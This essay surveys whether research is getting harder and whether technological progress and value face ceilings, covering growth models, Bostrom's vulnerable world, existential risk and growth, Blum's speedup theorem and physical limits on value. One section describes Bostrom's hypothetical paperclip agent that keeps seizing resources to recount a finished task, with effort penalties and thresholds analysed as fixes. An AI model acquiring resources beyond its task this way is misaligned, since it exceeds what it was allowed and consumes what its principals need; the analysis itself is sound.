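*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) compares productivity growth with the research effort behind it. It measures effort as an effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by this number. In the United States, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, which implies that productivity growth is a little over half of what it was.

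The same researchers found that sustaining Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Crawford's *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*, a chapter of a book on the philosophy of progress, explains that early chipmakers could make gains by mechanizing manual work. Later chipmakers had to make features so small that the randomness of individual atoms spoils the pattern and electrons can leak through the switches.

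Most of these models predict a fall in research productivity, including those with no ceiling, so these numbers don't show that ideas are running out. In the Pareto example, keeping growth at 2% a year takes 4% more ideas every year. The Slate Star Codex post *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) argues that we should by default expect constant progress from exponentially growing effort. If ten founders of psychology made ten revolutionary discoveries in a generation, we shouldn't expect a hundred thousand psychologists to make a hundred thousand. Likewise, if economic growth had risen in proportion to research effort, a rate of 2% in 1930 would by now be 46%.

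Growth that fell towards zero while effort kept rising would be better evidence of a ceiling. In the American figures, growth fell by nearly half while effort rose 23-fold. That could be the start of such a decline, or effort may not have risen fast enough to sustain growth, given the tail of the distribution people are drawing from. The figures also measure output, so they would count a cheaper way of making something people already had plenty of.

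The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had found a similar pattern in science long before. According to his law of logarithmic returns, knowledge grows only with the logarithm of information. Exponential growth in information therefore produces only linear growth in knowledge, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher* explains. Rescher uses "knowledge" more narrowly than the rest of these sections do, to mean information that people have organized into a system. He measures progress partly by how many levels of classification the system needs. In a library where every heading divides into ten, for example, a thousand items need three levels and a million need six.

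His other reason concerns how science gets its data. Rescher (1996), in *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science*, compares research to exploring a space whose dimensions are physical quantities such as temperature, pressure and particle energy. People began in the conditions where they evolved and could observe a lot with their own senses. Each generation of instruments extends their reach, but once scientists have made the major findings within that reach, which Rescher calls "discovery saturation", further progress requires better and more expensive equipment. He doesn't think the discoveries ever end, because he assumes that nature is just as rich in new phenomena far from the conditions where people evolved as it is near them.

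That may be true of phenomena in general but not of useful ones. People live at ordinary temperatures and pressures, so an effect that appears only under extreme conditions is useful only if somebody can afford to create those conditions. Sometimes they can, as with the superconducting magnets in hospital scanners, which work at a few degrees above absolute zero. But it's hard to see why the share of discoveries that are useful should stay the same as the conditions become more extreme.

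*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) tested the law on publications in nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. The law held except in the early phases of each discipline, when a square-root law seemed to fit better (a hundred times the effort gives ten times the result). The higher the standard of quality, the more slowly results accumulated. Mathematics and physics showed similar patterns even though mathematicians don't need expensive instruments, which suggests that the cost of instruments is not the whole explanation. However, the number of new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics showed constant or increasing returns, even as first-rate contributors became relatively scarcer.

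The random-draw model is a simple way to explain Rescher's law. If a first-rate result is one that beats everything before it, the number of such results grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts, with or without a ceiling. Rescher's law therefore doesn't show whether there is a ceiling.

### New lines of technology

Research on a particular technology may well run out while overall progress continues. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) built a growth model around this possibility in *Resetting the Innovation Clock*. Their example is the camera. Manufacturers improved film cameras from simple boxes to sophisticated single-lens reflex models until little was left to improve. Digital cameras then gave engineers sensors and image-processing software to improve.

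In the model, each established firm improves its product until, at some random moment, it permanently runs out of ideas. Its product then falls behind and eventually disappears. Meanwhile, new firms introduce new products, each with its own room for improvement. The result is steady growth, even though every line of technology eventually ends.

Aghion and colleagues chose the model's parameters to match American data on business establishments, which stand in for products. In the resulting model, a product stops improving after a little over four years on average, and a new one starts at 87% of the average quality. Improvements to existing products contribute 1.78 percentage points of the 2% annual growth. New products directly add only 0.22 points, because they contribute 0.33 by increasing variety but subtract 0.11 by starting below average quality. Without new products, though, growth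 would eventually stop. With a constant population, the model economy still grows by 1.78% a year, whereas growth in Kortum's model would end.

The optimistic result depends on the quality at which new products start. Suppose, to simplify, that every product line can improve tenfold. If each new line starts at a quality of 1, no product gets past 10, however many lines people discover. If each starts at 87% of the previous line's peak, the peaks are 10, 87, 757 and so on without limit. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that growth in quality would stall without the second assumption. They support it with evidence that newer American manufacturing plants start out more productive than older ones did.

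That is reasonable evidence about recent decades, but it can't show that the pattern continues indefinitely. The model also assumes that discovering a new line always takes the same amount of labour, even though ideas within each line get harder to find. If the best possible line had a maximum quality, new lines would eventually have to start closer and closer to that maximum, with less and less room to improve. Four years is also a very short life for a line of technology. Film photography lasted for more than a century, so the calibration probably describes the turnover of businesses better than that of fundamental inventions.

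Crawford makes a similar case from history in reply to the economist Robert Gordon, who wrote that innovations such as electricity and the car "could only happen once". Crawford says that all inventions happen only once and that ideas have been getting harder to find since the Stone Age. That alone would have slowed long-run growth, but growth accelerated because there were more and better-educated researchers with better tools. He accepts that a field can run out like a mine, but expects people to keep finding new fields, as they did with computing in the twentieth century and mRNA technology in the twenty-first.

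This is good evidence that a ceiling need not be close just because research is getting harder. It is weaker evidence that no ceiling exists, since growth can accelerate for a long time before reaching one. Crawford also says that there will be things to invent as long as people have unmet desires, but some desires, such as travelling faster than light, may be impossible for any invention to satisfy.

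He is more worried about a shortage of researchers. If the world's population levels off by the end of the century, as the United Nations projects, growth in Jones's models would eventually fade. Crawford suggests that AI researchers could solve this problem, since making more of them would take only capital and energy. They would greatly increase the number of draws, but how much the best idea improved would depend on the tail of the distribution. A millionfold increase in ideas would make the best one about a thousand times better in the Pareto example and add about 14 to it in the exponential example. In the uniform example, it would add almost nothing if the civilization were already near the ceiling.

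### A tail nobody has reached

People could avoid some of this uncertainty by studying what particular technologies could do before anyone builds them. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for the motion of a rocket and calculated that liquid fuels could make it fast enough for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, cites this as evidence that such calculations can succeed. The article acknowledges that its examples were chosen because they succeeded and that the failures might look much less impressive.

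Epoch AI's main complaint is that people often claim advanced AI would soon deliver molecular nanotechnology or swarms of solar collectors around the sun, but rarely estimate how hard those things are to develop. The article proposes choosing one technology, defining it precisely, making assumptions about the AI workers available, and estimating how long they would need. Epoch AI found only one public example, by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system and found that an economy with abundant robot labour could double the system on a timescale of weeks.

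A calculation like Tsiolkovsky's gives information about the tail without anyone having to draw from it. It shows that the best possible method is at least as good as the one on paper, but not how much better methods could get. For most technologies, nobody has worked out even this lower bound.

Past discoveries are a poor guide to which distribution will produce better ideas in the long run. Kortum reports that estimates of how strongly productivity responds to accumulated research imply a Pareto exponent above 10, a much thinner tail than in the table. With an exponent of exactly 10, the best of a million ideas has an expected quality of only 4.3, compared with 14.4 for the exponential distribution. The Pareto distribution overtakes the exponential only after more than a quadrillion ideas, so a civilization that judged by its first million would rank the two incorrectly for the long run.

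A ceiling can be invisible in the same way. Two civilizations could both draw ideas from the exponential distribution, except that no idea in the second can have a quality above 20. After a million ideas each, their best methods have an expected quality of 14.4, and the chance that the first has found anything above 20 is about one in 500. The difference would almost certainly not show in their histories. Under Jones's assumptions, a million ideas come from 20 ingredients and a trillion from 40. Once both civilizations had doubled their ingredients, the first could expect its best method to have a quality of about 28, while the second would be stuck at 20.

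## Which fixed goals keep calling for more capability?

If a method of quality 5 is enough for everything wanted by the civilization whose best method can never exceed 20, that civilization reached saturation long ago, and better ideas would make no difference to it. But some fixed goals never reach saturation.

### Goals with no top score

Suppose two civilizations each have a million units of resources, and supporting a good life takes ten units. The first civilization has 10,000 members and wants all of them to live well, which takes 100,000 units. The second wants as many good lives as possible, so it uses all its resources to support 100,000 people. Then both discover how to support a good life with five units. The first civilization saves 50,000 units, but it already had 900,000 to spare. The second can now support 200,000 people, which doubles its utility if it values every life equally.

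The first civilization's goal is *satiable*, meaning that some attainable outcome meets it in full. Eradicating smallpox was also a satiable goal. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and no vaccine invented since could advance that goal further. A satiable goal can still become harder to meet if the world changes. If the first civilization's population grew past 200,000, the civilization would need another discovery to keep everyone living well.

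The second civilization's goal has no top score, so any gain in efficiency is useful. Finite resources can still impose a ceiling, as in the earlier example of a trillion happy lives. Some maximizing goals do have a top score. For example, a health ministry that wants the largest possible share of children to reach the age of five can't do better than 100%.

### Contests with rivals

A goal can have a top score and still require new capability forever if the score depends on what rivals do. Suppose two equally strong powers each care only about their share of their combined military strength. If one doubles its strength, its share rises from a half to two-thirds. If the other then doubles too, both are back at a half, with twice as many weapons to maintain.

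The biologist Leigh Van Valen described something similar in evolution in 1973. He found that, among groups of similar organisms, the chance of dying out hardly depended on how long a group had survived, though one might have expected older groups to be better at surviving. Van Valen's explanation, the *Red Queen hypothesis*, was that a species' environment consists largely of other species, which keep adapting too. The name comes from the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice she has to run as fast as she can just to stay where she is.

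The economist Fred Hirsch made a related point about consumption in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). A *positional good* is one whose value to its owner depends on having more of it than others do. For example, a university degree gives a job applicant less of an advantage once most other applicants have one. Research that makes everyone richer can't also move everyone up relative to others. Keynes had earlier suggested that the desire to be superior to others might be insatiable.

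Two powers that each want a larger share of military strength can make gains of the same size forever, because each keeps undoing the other's gains, as in the earlier cycle of new weapons and new defences. But their shares always add up to one, so however much they discover, the two together end up no better off by their own standards, apart from any useful by-products.

The nuclear arms race shows that some goals in a contest can be met with limited capability. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), reports that the superpowers' arsenals peaked at 70,000 warheads in 1986, more than enough to devastate civilization. Yet nuclear strategists widely believe that the standoff was already fairly stable by the mid-1960s, when each side could expect to strike back after a surprise attack. Missile submarines were especially useful because an attacker had practically no chance of finding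 them all. A force that can survive a first strike deters an attack even if the other side has more warheads, so a country that wants only deterrence can have enough weapons.

New technology can change how much capability is enough. Bostrom imagines an invention that makes submarines easy to track, which could give whoever struck first a decisive advantage. Even defensive technology can be destabilizing. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a leading military power that expected its rivals to develop the same defences might feel pressure to attack while it still had the upper hand.

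Rivals could also agree to stop. Both powers in the example would be better off with 10 units each than with 20, since their shares would be the same and their costs lower. Bostrom thinks treaties and nonproliferation efforts are part of the reason only nine states have nuclear weapons. A single world authority could end military rivalry between states altogether.

This seems right in principle, but maintaining an agreement also takes capability. Each side has to detect cheating, and better ways of hiding weapons create a need for better ways of finding them. A world authority might avoid that problem, but people living under it would still compete for positional goods such as the best jobs.

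### Security against undiscovered dangers

Even a civilization without rivals has to protect itself from dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

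In the search models, a bad idea does no harm because producers ignore it. A black ball is an idea that most people would like to ignore but somebody will use. Bostrom's main example is a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make. Actual nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If household materials had been enough, governments could not have kept the secret for long, and a few of the many people able to destroy a city would have done so.

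Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world economic output falling by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

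The goal of survival has an upper limit, because nobody can be safer than certain to survive. But if invention keeps adding dangers, a civilization may need new protection just to stay as safe as it was.

Some of that protection would be political. Bostrom argues that only much stronger policing and global governance could stabilize a vulnerable world in general. In one scenario, everybody wears cameras and microphones, and software scans the recordings for signs that someone is preparing mass destruction. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. He says almost nothing about the potential downsides, which he considers well known, and he doesn't claim to have shown that such measures would be desirable overall.

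In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that invention is not much like drawing balls at random. Engineers develop technologies step by step from existing ones, so researchers could map the possible technologies and identify the dangerous ones in advance. A good mechanic has a similar mental map of what a car's parts do, whereas someone who knows nothing about cars has no idea which of the thousands of parts has failed.

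Bostrom partly anticipates this objection. He suggests that the balls might have textures that give clues to their colours, and he recommends slowing down dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, which requires some foresight. Making the map would be a huge research project, so under Ćirković's proposal a civilization would still need more knowledge for its security, though of a different kind.

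It is also unclear how reliable such a map could be. Ćirković answers doubts about its feasibility with examples of experts who wrongly declared something impossible, such as Orville Wright, who said no aircraft would ever fly from New York to Paris. But these examples show how badly experts can misjudge future technology, which is a reason to distrust their maps.

Ćirković also worries that intensive surveillance could lead to totalitarianism, which would radicalize more people and so increase the danger. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, surveillance could create some of the demand for more surveillance. The idea is plausible, but a novel isn't evidence of how large the effect would be.

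Hobson and Corry (2023) ask in *Existential security* whether policies meant to protect humanity from such threats would do so or would instead globalize power. Ćirković thinks they partly misunderstand Bostrom, whose measures would increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the size of the threat.

### Would it be safer to stop exploring?

Bostrom calls halting invention to avoid its dangers "exceedingly unpromising" as a general policy, because inventive activity would have to cease almost everywhere in the world. He also thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. But if a civilization could stop inventing, would it be safer?

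*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts with a simple model in which the yearly risk of a man-made catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. A civilization that stops developing keeps its current risk forever. If that risk is 0.1% a year, the civilization has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years, but only about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving ten thousand. If it keeps developing and the risk halves every century, its chance of never suffering such a catastrophe is about 87%. If progress is twice as fast, so that the risk halves every fifty years, the chance is 93%.

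Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the danger of stagnation by imagining that the world returned to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than today, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs and other hazards of the past century again. If the world returned to 1924 enough times, they would presumably suffer a catastrophe eventually.

In this model, faster progress helps only if later technology is safer. If the risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain however fast progress is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the risk to fall because, as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their lives become more valuable, so they give up more consumption to reduce risk.

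For example, one version of their model allows a case in which doubling the level of technology doubles the risk if people keep consuming the same share of what they could produce, while halving that share cuts the risk to a quarter. A civilization that doubled its technology and kept its total consumption constant would therefore halve its risk. So a civilization whose ordinary wants were nearly satisfied could still benefit from new capability by spending the gains on safety.

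A commenter in an online discussion titled *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* suggested that if growth stopped for a thousand years, risk would drop to near zero because nobody would be inventing new dangers. Whether this is right depends on where the risk comes from. Stopping research wouldn't get rid of existing nuclear weapons, but it would prevent accidents in untried experiments.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider this second kind of risk. Suppose a thousand possible experiments each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of surviving all of them is 37%, whether they take a decade or a millennium. Stopping after the first hundred raises the chance of survival to 90%. A civilization that stops exploring meets fewer new dangers, but is less able to deal with the ones it already has.

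In a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article for business readers, they add that growth can be too fast for safety if running experiments faster increases their total risk. But as long as existing technology carries any risk, the safest rate remains above zero.

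This is a good argument against a permanent and complete stop, but a much weaker guide to the best speed, because nobody has reliable estimates of how much risk comes from existing technology and how much from future experiments. The argument for faster growth also depends on all technologies speeding up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology speeds up while protective measures improve on their old schedule, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a "technology explosion", a period of extremely rapid technological progress, would significantly increase the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years. It recommends taking opportunities to develop protective technologies, much as Bostrom does.

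The need for better protection might eventually fade. If a civilization had found all the important technologies and made them safe, the main remaining dangers would be natural ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural risk of human extinction is below one in 870,000 per year. Further research could then reduce the yearly risk by at most about one in a million. But Bostrom mentions a worse possibility, that destruction is easier than protection even at technological maturity. Protective technology would then have reached its limit while security was still low, and only better policing or governance could help.

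### Checking that a task is finished

A task can be finite and still take unlimited effort if the agent wants to be certain it has finished. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an artificial agent whose only goal is to make a million paperclips. After making them, the agent can't be completely sure that it counted correctly or that its memory is reliable, so it might keep gathering resources to recount the paperclips and look for mistakes.

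Suppose the agent starts with a 1% chance of having failed, and each recount finds and corrects nine-tenths of any remaining errors. The first recount raises the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. After ten recounts the chance of failure is one in a trillion, so all later recounts together can't raise the chance of success by more than that.

A person would have stopped checking long before this, because people have other things to do. But suppose the agent maximizes expected utility, and its utility is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, whatever else happens. Resources it doesn't use for checking are then worth nothing to it, so it will keep checking for a gain of slightly under one in a trillion. A civilization with a bounded goal could therefore be almost completely saturated and still use everything it had.

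A small penalty for effort would make the agent stop recounting. If each recount reduced utility by 0.0001, the first two would be worth doing and the third would not. Making the penalty ten times smaller would justify only one more. For people, the penalty is usually that recounting paperclips takes time away from their other goals.

Another solution is to set a threshold for "good enough". If the agent only needs a 99.9% chance of success, it can stop after one recount. Bostrom warns that a threshold doesn't rule out extravagant plans. A plan that uses a whole planet's resources to make success as likely as possible also meets the 99.9% standard, so an agent with no reason to prefer plans that take less effort might choose it. A threshold combined with a penalty for effort works better, because the agent then has a reason to choose the plan that meets the threshold with the least effort.

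### Tasks with no best program

Some computing tasks can always be done faster. The computer scientist Manuel Blum proved this in 1967 with his *speedup theorem*. You can choose any computable rule for how much faster a new program must be, however large the improvement. There is then a computable task such that, for every program that performs it, another program performs it faster by that amount on all but finitely many inputs.

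*Favorite Theorems* (2005), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes a task for which any program that takes t steps can be replaced by one that takes log t. If the first program needed 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps for some large input, far more than any computer could carry out, the second would need about 1,000. A third program would need about ten, provided the input was large enough for both improvements to apply.

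Hartmanis and Hopcroft, in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity* (1971), point out that for some tasks, whatever program people use on a fast computer, another program would run faster even on a slow one. They also show that not every task has this property. But the encyclopedia entry *Blum's speedup theorem* notes that almost all computable yes-or-no tasks can be sped up, under a topological definition of "almost all".

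*Ten Years of Speedup* (van Emde Boas, 1975) gives several reasons why the theorem may not matter in practice, so a civilization that wanted to perform such a task as efficiently as possible might not have an endless supply of useful discoveries. One reason is that nobody can write a general procedure that takes any program for such a task and produces the faster one. In Blum's kind of example, people can narrow the search to a finite list of programs that are about equally fast, but some give wrong answers and there is no general way to tell which.

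The faster program may also be enormous. Helm and Young proved in *On size vs. efficiency for programs admitting speed-ups* (1971) that for some tasks, a much faster program has to be so much larger that no computable function bounds the increase in size. The speed-up may also appear only on huge inputs. Van Emde Boas remarks that an improvement that begins at inputs beyond 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is worthless for practical computing.

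Endless speedup is possible only because there are infinitely many inputs. The total running time on any finite list of inputs is a whole number of steps, so it can't keep falling forever. If a civilization will only ever run the task on a particular finite list, some program has the lowest possible total, even though no program is best for the task as a whole. People also often don't need the fastest program. Someone who needs an answer by morning gains nothing from a program that finishes at midnight instead of 3 a.m.

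The tasks in Blum's proof are also artificial, because they were built specifically to have this property. A commenter on *Favorite Theorems* offers a more natural example, multiplying tables of numbers called matrices. For matrices with n rows and n columns, the running time grows roughly as n raised to some power. The commenter cites a proof by Coppersmith and Winograd that no single method in a well-known family achieves the lowest possible power, so each method can be improved on. But the power can't fall below 2, because the answer contains n² numbers. The improvements can therefore go on forever while getting smaller and smaller.

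Van Emde Boas also describes a simpler kind of speedup, which Gödel noticed in 1936. Adding an unprovable statement to a formal system as a new axiom makes new theorems provable, and it also allows much shorter proofs of some theorems that were already provable. So the endless growth of mathematics can sometimes help with old problems too. But van Emde Boas doubts that this makes much difference to working mathematicians, because the original proofs may be so long that even the shortened ones are too long to use.

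## Do physical limits put a ceiling on value?

Even a civilization that wants as many good lives as possible may face a ceiling, because the matter, energy and space it can reach may be finite.

### Ten thousand more years of growth

The economist Robin Hanson made a simple version of this argument in *Limits To Growth*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. The world economy was then doubling about every fifteen years. Ten thousand years at that rate would be 667 doublings, multiplying the economy by about 10²⁰⁰. Our galaxy, which holds most of the mass within a million light years, has about 10⁷⁰ atoms. If the starting population is ten billion, each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's living standard (10¹⁰ × 10²⁰⁰ / 10⁷⁰), or one person 10¹⁴⁰ times better off.

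The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) points out that after only 3,000 years of growth, every atom in the galaxy would have to support one person at today's living standard.

Slower growth only postpones the problem. *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) considers 2% annual growth for 100,000 years, which multiplies the economy by 1.02¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁶⁰. Since nothing travels faster than light, people could settle little beyond our galaxy in that time. Sandberg and Manheim then calculate how much growth the galaxy could support if people turned its entire mass, about 3 × 10⁴² kilograms, into something valuable.

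| What the galaxy's mass becomes | Total value over 100,000 years | Annual growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium, at its 2007 price | $1.5 × 10⁴⁹ | 0.075% |
| People who each produce $1 million a year | $4 × 10⁵¹ | 0.08% |
| People who each produce as much as today's whole world economy | $4 × 10⁵⁹ | 0.1% |
| People who each produce a googol (10¹⁰⁰) dollars a year | $4 × 10¹⁴⁵ | 0.3% |

The last row comes from dividing the galaxy's mass by 70 kilograms, which gives 4 × 10⁴⁰ people, then multiplying by 10¹⁰⁰ dollars and 100,000 years, which gives $4 × 10¹⁴⁵. Sandberg and Manheim put the present value of all human output at $5 × 10¹⁶, so the total is about 10¹²⁹ times larger, which works out to growth of 0.3% a year over 100,000 years. (Discounting $100 trillion a year at 2%, as they do, gives $5 × 10¹⁵, but the correction barely changes the growth rates.) All this assumes that people fill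 the galaxy immediately and need no food or air.

Anything that grows by a steady percentage each year will eventually outgrow the matter a civilization controls, even if the civilization expands at the speed of light. After t years it fills a sphere whose volume is proportional to t³, so its matter grows at most with the cube of time. The growth rate of t³ is 3/t, which is 3% a year in the hundredth year, 0.3% in the thousandth and 0.03% in the ten-thousandth.

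Even this slow growth eventually ends, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating and carries distant galaxies away too fast for anyone to catch. According to Sandberg and Manheim, nobody starting from Earth can ever reach anything now more than about 14.5 billion light years away. So there is a ceiling on value for a civilization that simply wants as many living human bodies as possible.

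### Value without more matter

But most people don't value things by weight. A computer chip is worth far more than the sand its silicon came from. The economist Bryan Caplan raised this objection to Hanson on Econlib (2009), writing that "Economics is about value, not matter". He asked why growth couldn't continue forever in simulations, with everybody presiding over a private utopia, if people accept virtual goods as substitutes for real ones.

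One answer is that simulations need computers, which need matter and energy. Hanson's atoms may be the wrong unit, because light could store much more information, as the computer scientist Nick Szabo argued on his blog Unenumerated (2009). Sandberg and Manheim's figures support him. Storing one bit per atom, with all the galaxy's ordinary matter turned into carbon, would give about 10⁶⁷ bits, while converting the galaxy's whole mass into light would give about 10¹⁰⁵. But growth of 2% a year would use up that extra capacity in about 4,400 years, and Szabo himself thought that using light would only delay the limit.

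Caplan's second post, also on Econlib (2009), avoids this answer. He imagines a universe containing one person and one excellent virtual reality machine, in which whatever the person thinks of happens. He asks why we shouldn't say that this person's standard of living is infinitely higher than ours. The machine needn't get any bigger, so whether value has a ceiling depends on how valuable a single life or experience can be.

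### How good could one experience be?

In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Holden Karnofsky accepts that a few atoms could in principle support an enormous economy. This could happen if people discovered an experience that the market valued at $10⁸⁵, about 10⁷¹ times what the world now produces in a year, and even one person had it.

But if you valued an experience that much, were risk-neutral, and valued your own life at about a year of world output, you would gladly accept a gamble that gave you a 1 in 10⁷¹ chance of the experience and otherwise killed you immediately. If one person for every atom in the galaxy took this gamble, there would still be about a 90% chance that all of them died without having the experience.

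Karnofsky also tries to build up to such values from ordinary life. He supposes that the best second of your life was worth as much as the world's annual output, and that you could have a whole year of such seconds. He says a year has about 3 × 10⁸ seconds, which is ten times too many. With the correct figure, if every atom in the galaxy were a person having this perfect year, total value would be about 3 × 10⁷⁷ times today's. Growth of 2% a year would reach that total in about 9,000 years. Using his figure adds only about 116 years, so the mistake doesn't affect his conclusion. After another 1,200 years of growth, each person's year would have to be about 20 billion times as valuable as the perfect one.

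The assumption of risk neutrality matters more. Karnofsky calls it "iffy" and says that a person might value the experience at much less than 10⁷¹ times their own life while still giving up an astronomical amount for it. Hanson's version of the gamble allows for some risk aversion. Suppose someone at subsistence level has a utility equal to the square root of their income, measured in multiples of subsistence income. Twenty times subsistence gives a utility of about 4.5, and 10¹⁴⁰ times gives 10⁷⁰. This person would turn down a guaranteed twentyfold raise for a gamble that pays the larger income only if 69 ten-sided dice all come up 1. Hanson doesn't believe that any experience could be that good for creatures like us.

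With more risk aversion, though, the gamble no longer seems absurd. If utility is the logarithm of income, the certain raise has a utility of 3.0 and the prize has a utility of 322, so the person needs only about a 1% chance of winning to take the gamble. Some people might well accept that. The gambles therefore can't rule out *income* reaching 10¹⁴⁰ times subsistence.

They are much better evidence about *utility*. Utilities are tied to choices between gambles, so if an outcome had 10⁷¹ times the utility of an ordinary life, people would accept Karnofsky's odds for a chance at it. Karnofsky says he means 2% growth in whatever is valuable about the economy, and such growth can't continue for ten thousand years unless people come to have preferences like these. With logarithmic utility, by contrast, 2% growth in income adds only the same small amount of utility every year, however long it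 continues.

Hanson's reply to Caplan includes a test that doesn't depend on attitudes to risk. Would a person live on half their normal income for most of their life in order to spend a tiny fraction of it as a god in the simulation? If the simulation were infinitely better, even a billionth of a second there should be enough, but it is hard to believe that anyone would agree to that.

These are intuitions about human beings, and both Hanson and Karnofsky allow that other kinds of minds might be capable of far greater value. But as Karnofsky points out, a civilization that understood value well enough to redesign minds for it would probably arrange matter in nearly the best way fairly soon, and so come close to the limit. It is hard to see why it would improve by 2% every year for thousands of years.

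### What a finite mind can rank

Sandberg and Manheim's second bound holds however value relates to matter. According to current physics, a finite region with finite energy has only finitely many distinguishable states. Anyone who ranks them all must put some state at the top, a finite number of steps above the bottom. The person ranking them is also a finite physical system, and so can tell apart only a limited number of levels of value.

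What if someone thinks that one good is *infinitely* better than another? Suppose a person would give up any number of blueberries for one banana, and any number of bananas to save one life, in a universe with room for at most nine of each. Assign 1 point to a blueberry, 10 to a banana and 100 to a life. The total is then a three-digit number in which lives always count first and bananas second, so finite numbers are enough to represent the ranking. In general, if there can be at most M of each good, the weights 1, M + 1 and (M + 1)² work. (Sandberg and Manheim give the last weight as M² + 1, which is too small. With M = 9 it makes a life worth 82, less than nine bananas and nine blueberries.)

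These weights can fail for gambles. They make a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a life worth less than one blueberry, but somebody who thinks lives are infinitely more important would still choose the chance. Sandberg and Manheim answer that a probability is meaningless for decisions if no possible evidence could convince the person that such an unlikely event had happened. If so, there is a smallest meaningful probability, and large enough finite weights can handle every gamble. Dismissing such small probabilities seems to be the weakest step in their argument, because an event can be too improbable for anyone ever to confirm and still have a probability above zero.

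Even if the argument works, the ceiling is extremely high. If the galaxy can store about 10¹⁰⁶ bits, it has up to 2 to the power of 10¹⁰⁶ distinguishable states. Value that grew by 2% a year and used a separate state for each doubling could keep growing for far longer than the stars will shine. Sandberg and Manheim themselves doubt that any plausible kind of value consists only of storing huge numbers, except perhaps for a badly designed AI whose goal was to have the largest possible number in its own memory.

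We also can't tell how good the best state is just from knowing that it exists, because the steps in a ranking can be any size. So this second bound is good evidence for a ceiling, but to estimate its height, we have to go back to resources and to how much people could value one experience.

### Finite storage and finite questions

The same limits apply to knowledge. The *Bekenstein bound* restricts how much information a sphere can hold, given its radius and energy. By Sandberg and Manheim's calculation, it allows 2.5 × 10¹⁰⁶ bits in the Milky Way and 8.3 × 10¹²¹ in the reachable universe. (They also give a figure of 10¹³⁴ bits for the Milky Way, which comes from multiplying a limit per cubic centimetre by the galaxy's volume. But that limit grows with surface area, so for the galaxy as a whole it allows only about 10¹¹² bits.)

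Mathematics is endless, but a civilization can hold only a finite amount of it at once. At one bit per carbon atom, the galaxy could store about 3 × 10⁶⁶ decimal digits of pi. If the record for computed digits kept growing as fast as it has since 2016, and distance were no obstacle, the digits would fill the galaxy in about four centuries.

A civilization whose memory was full could learn something new only by deleting something old. Its stock of knowledge, K(t), would stop growing, contrary to the assumption behind V(t), the utility of the civilization's best available option. Deleting knowledge needn't reduce V(t), because people could delete the least useful items first. For example, they could discard the digits of pi and keep a short program that recalculates them. To recover discarded experimental results, they would have to run the experiment again.

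Freeman Dyson proposed that a civilization could perform an unlimited amount of computation with a finite supply of energy by hibernating for longer and longer periods as the universe cooled. It could then go on learning and forgetting forever. Sandberg and Manheim explain that this fails if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, because the temperature then never falls below a certain minimum and correcting errors eventually uses up all the energy. On current physics, the total number of things anyone will ever learn is therefore finite too.

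*Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) derives a much smaller limit, a "finite question budget" for humanity, meaning how many questions people can put to AI systems. It starts with a high projection of the electricity American AI will use in 2028, 326 terawatt-hours. At 0.0005 watt-hours per token (a fragment of a word that a language model reads or writes) and 100 tokens per question, that is enough for 6.5 × 10¹⁵ questions a year, or about 2,200 per person per day. If a question and its answer take 1,000 tokens, the limit falls to about 225 per person per day.

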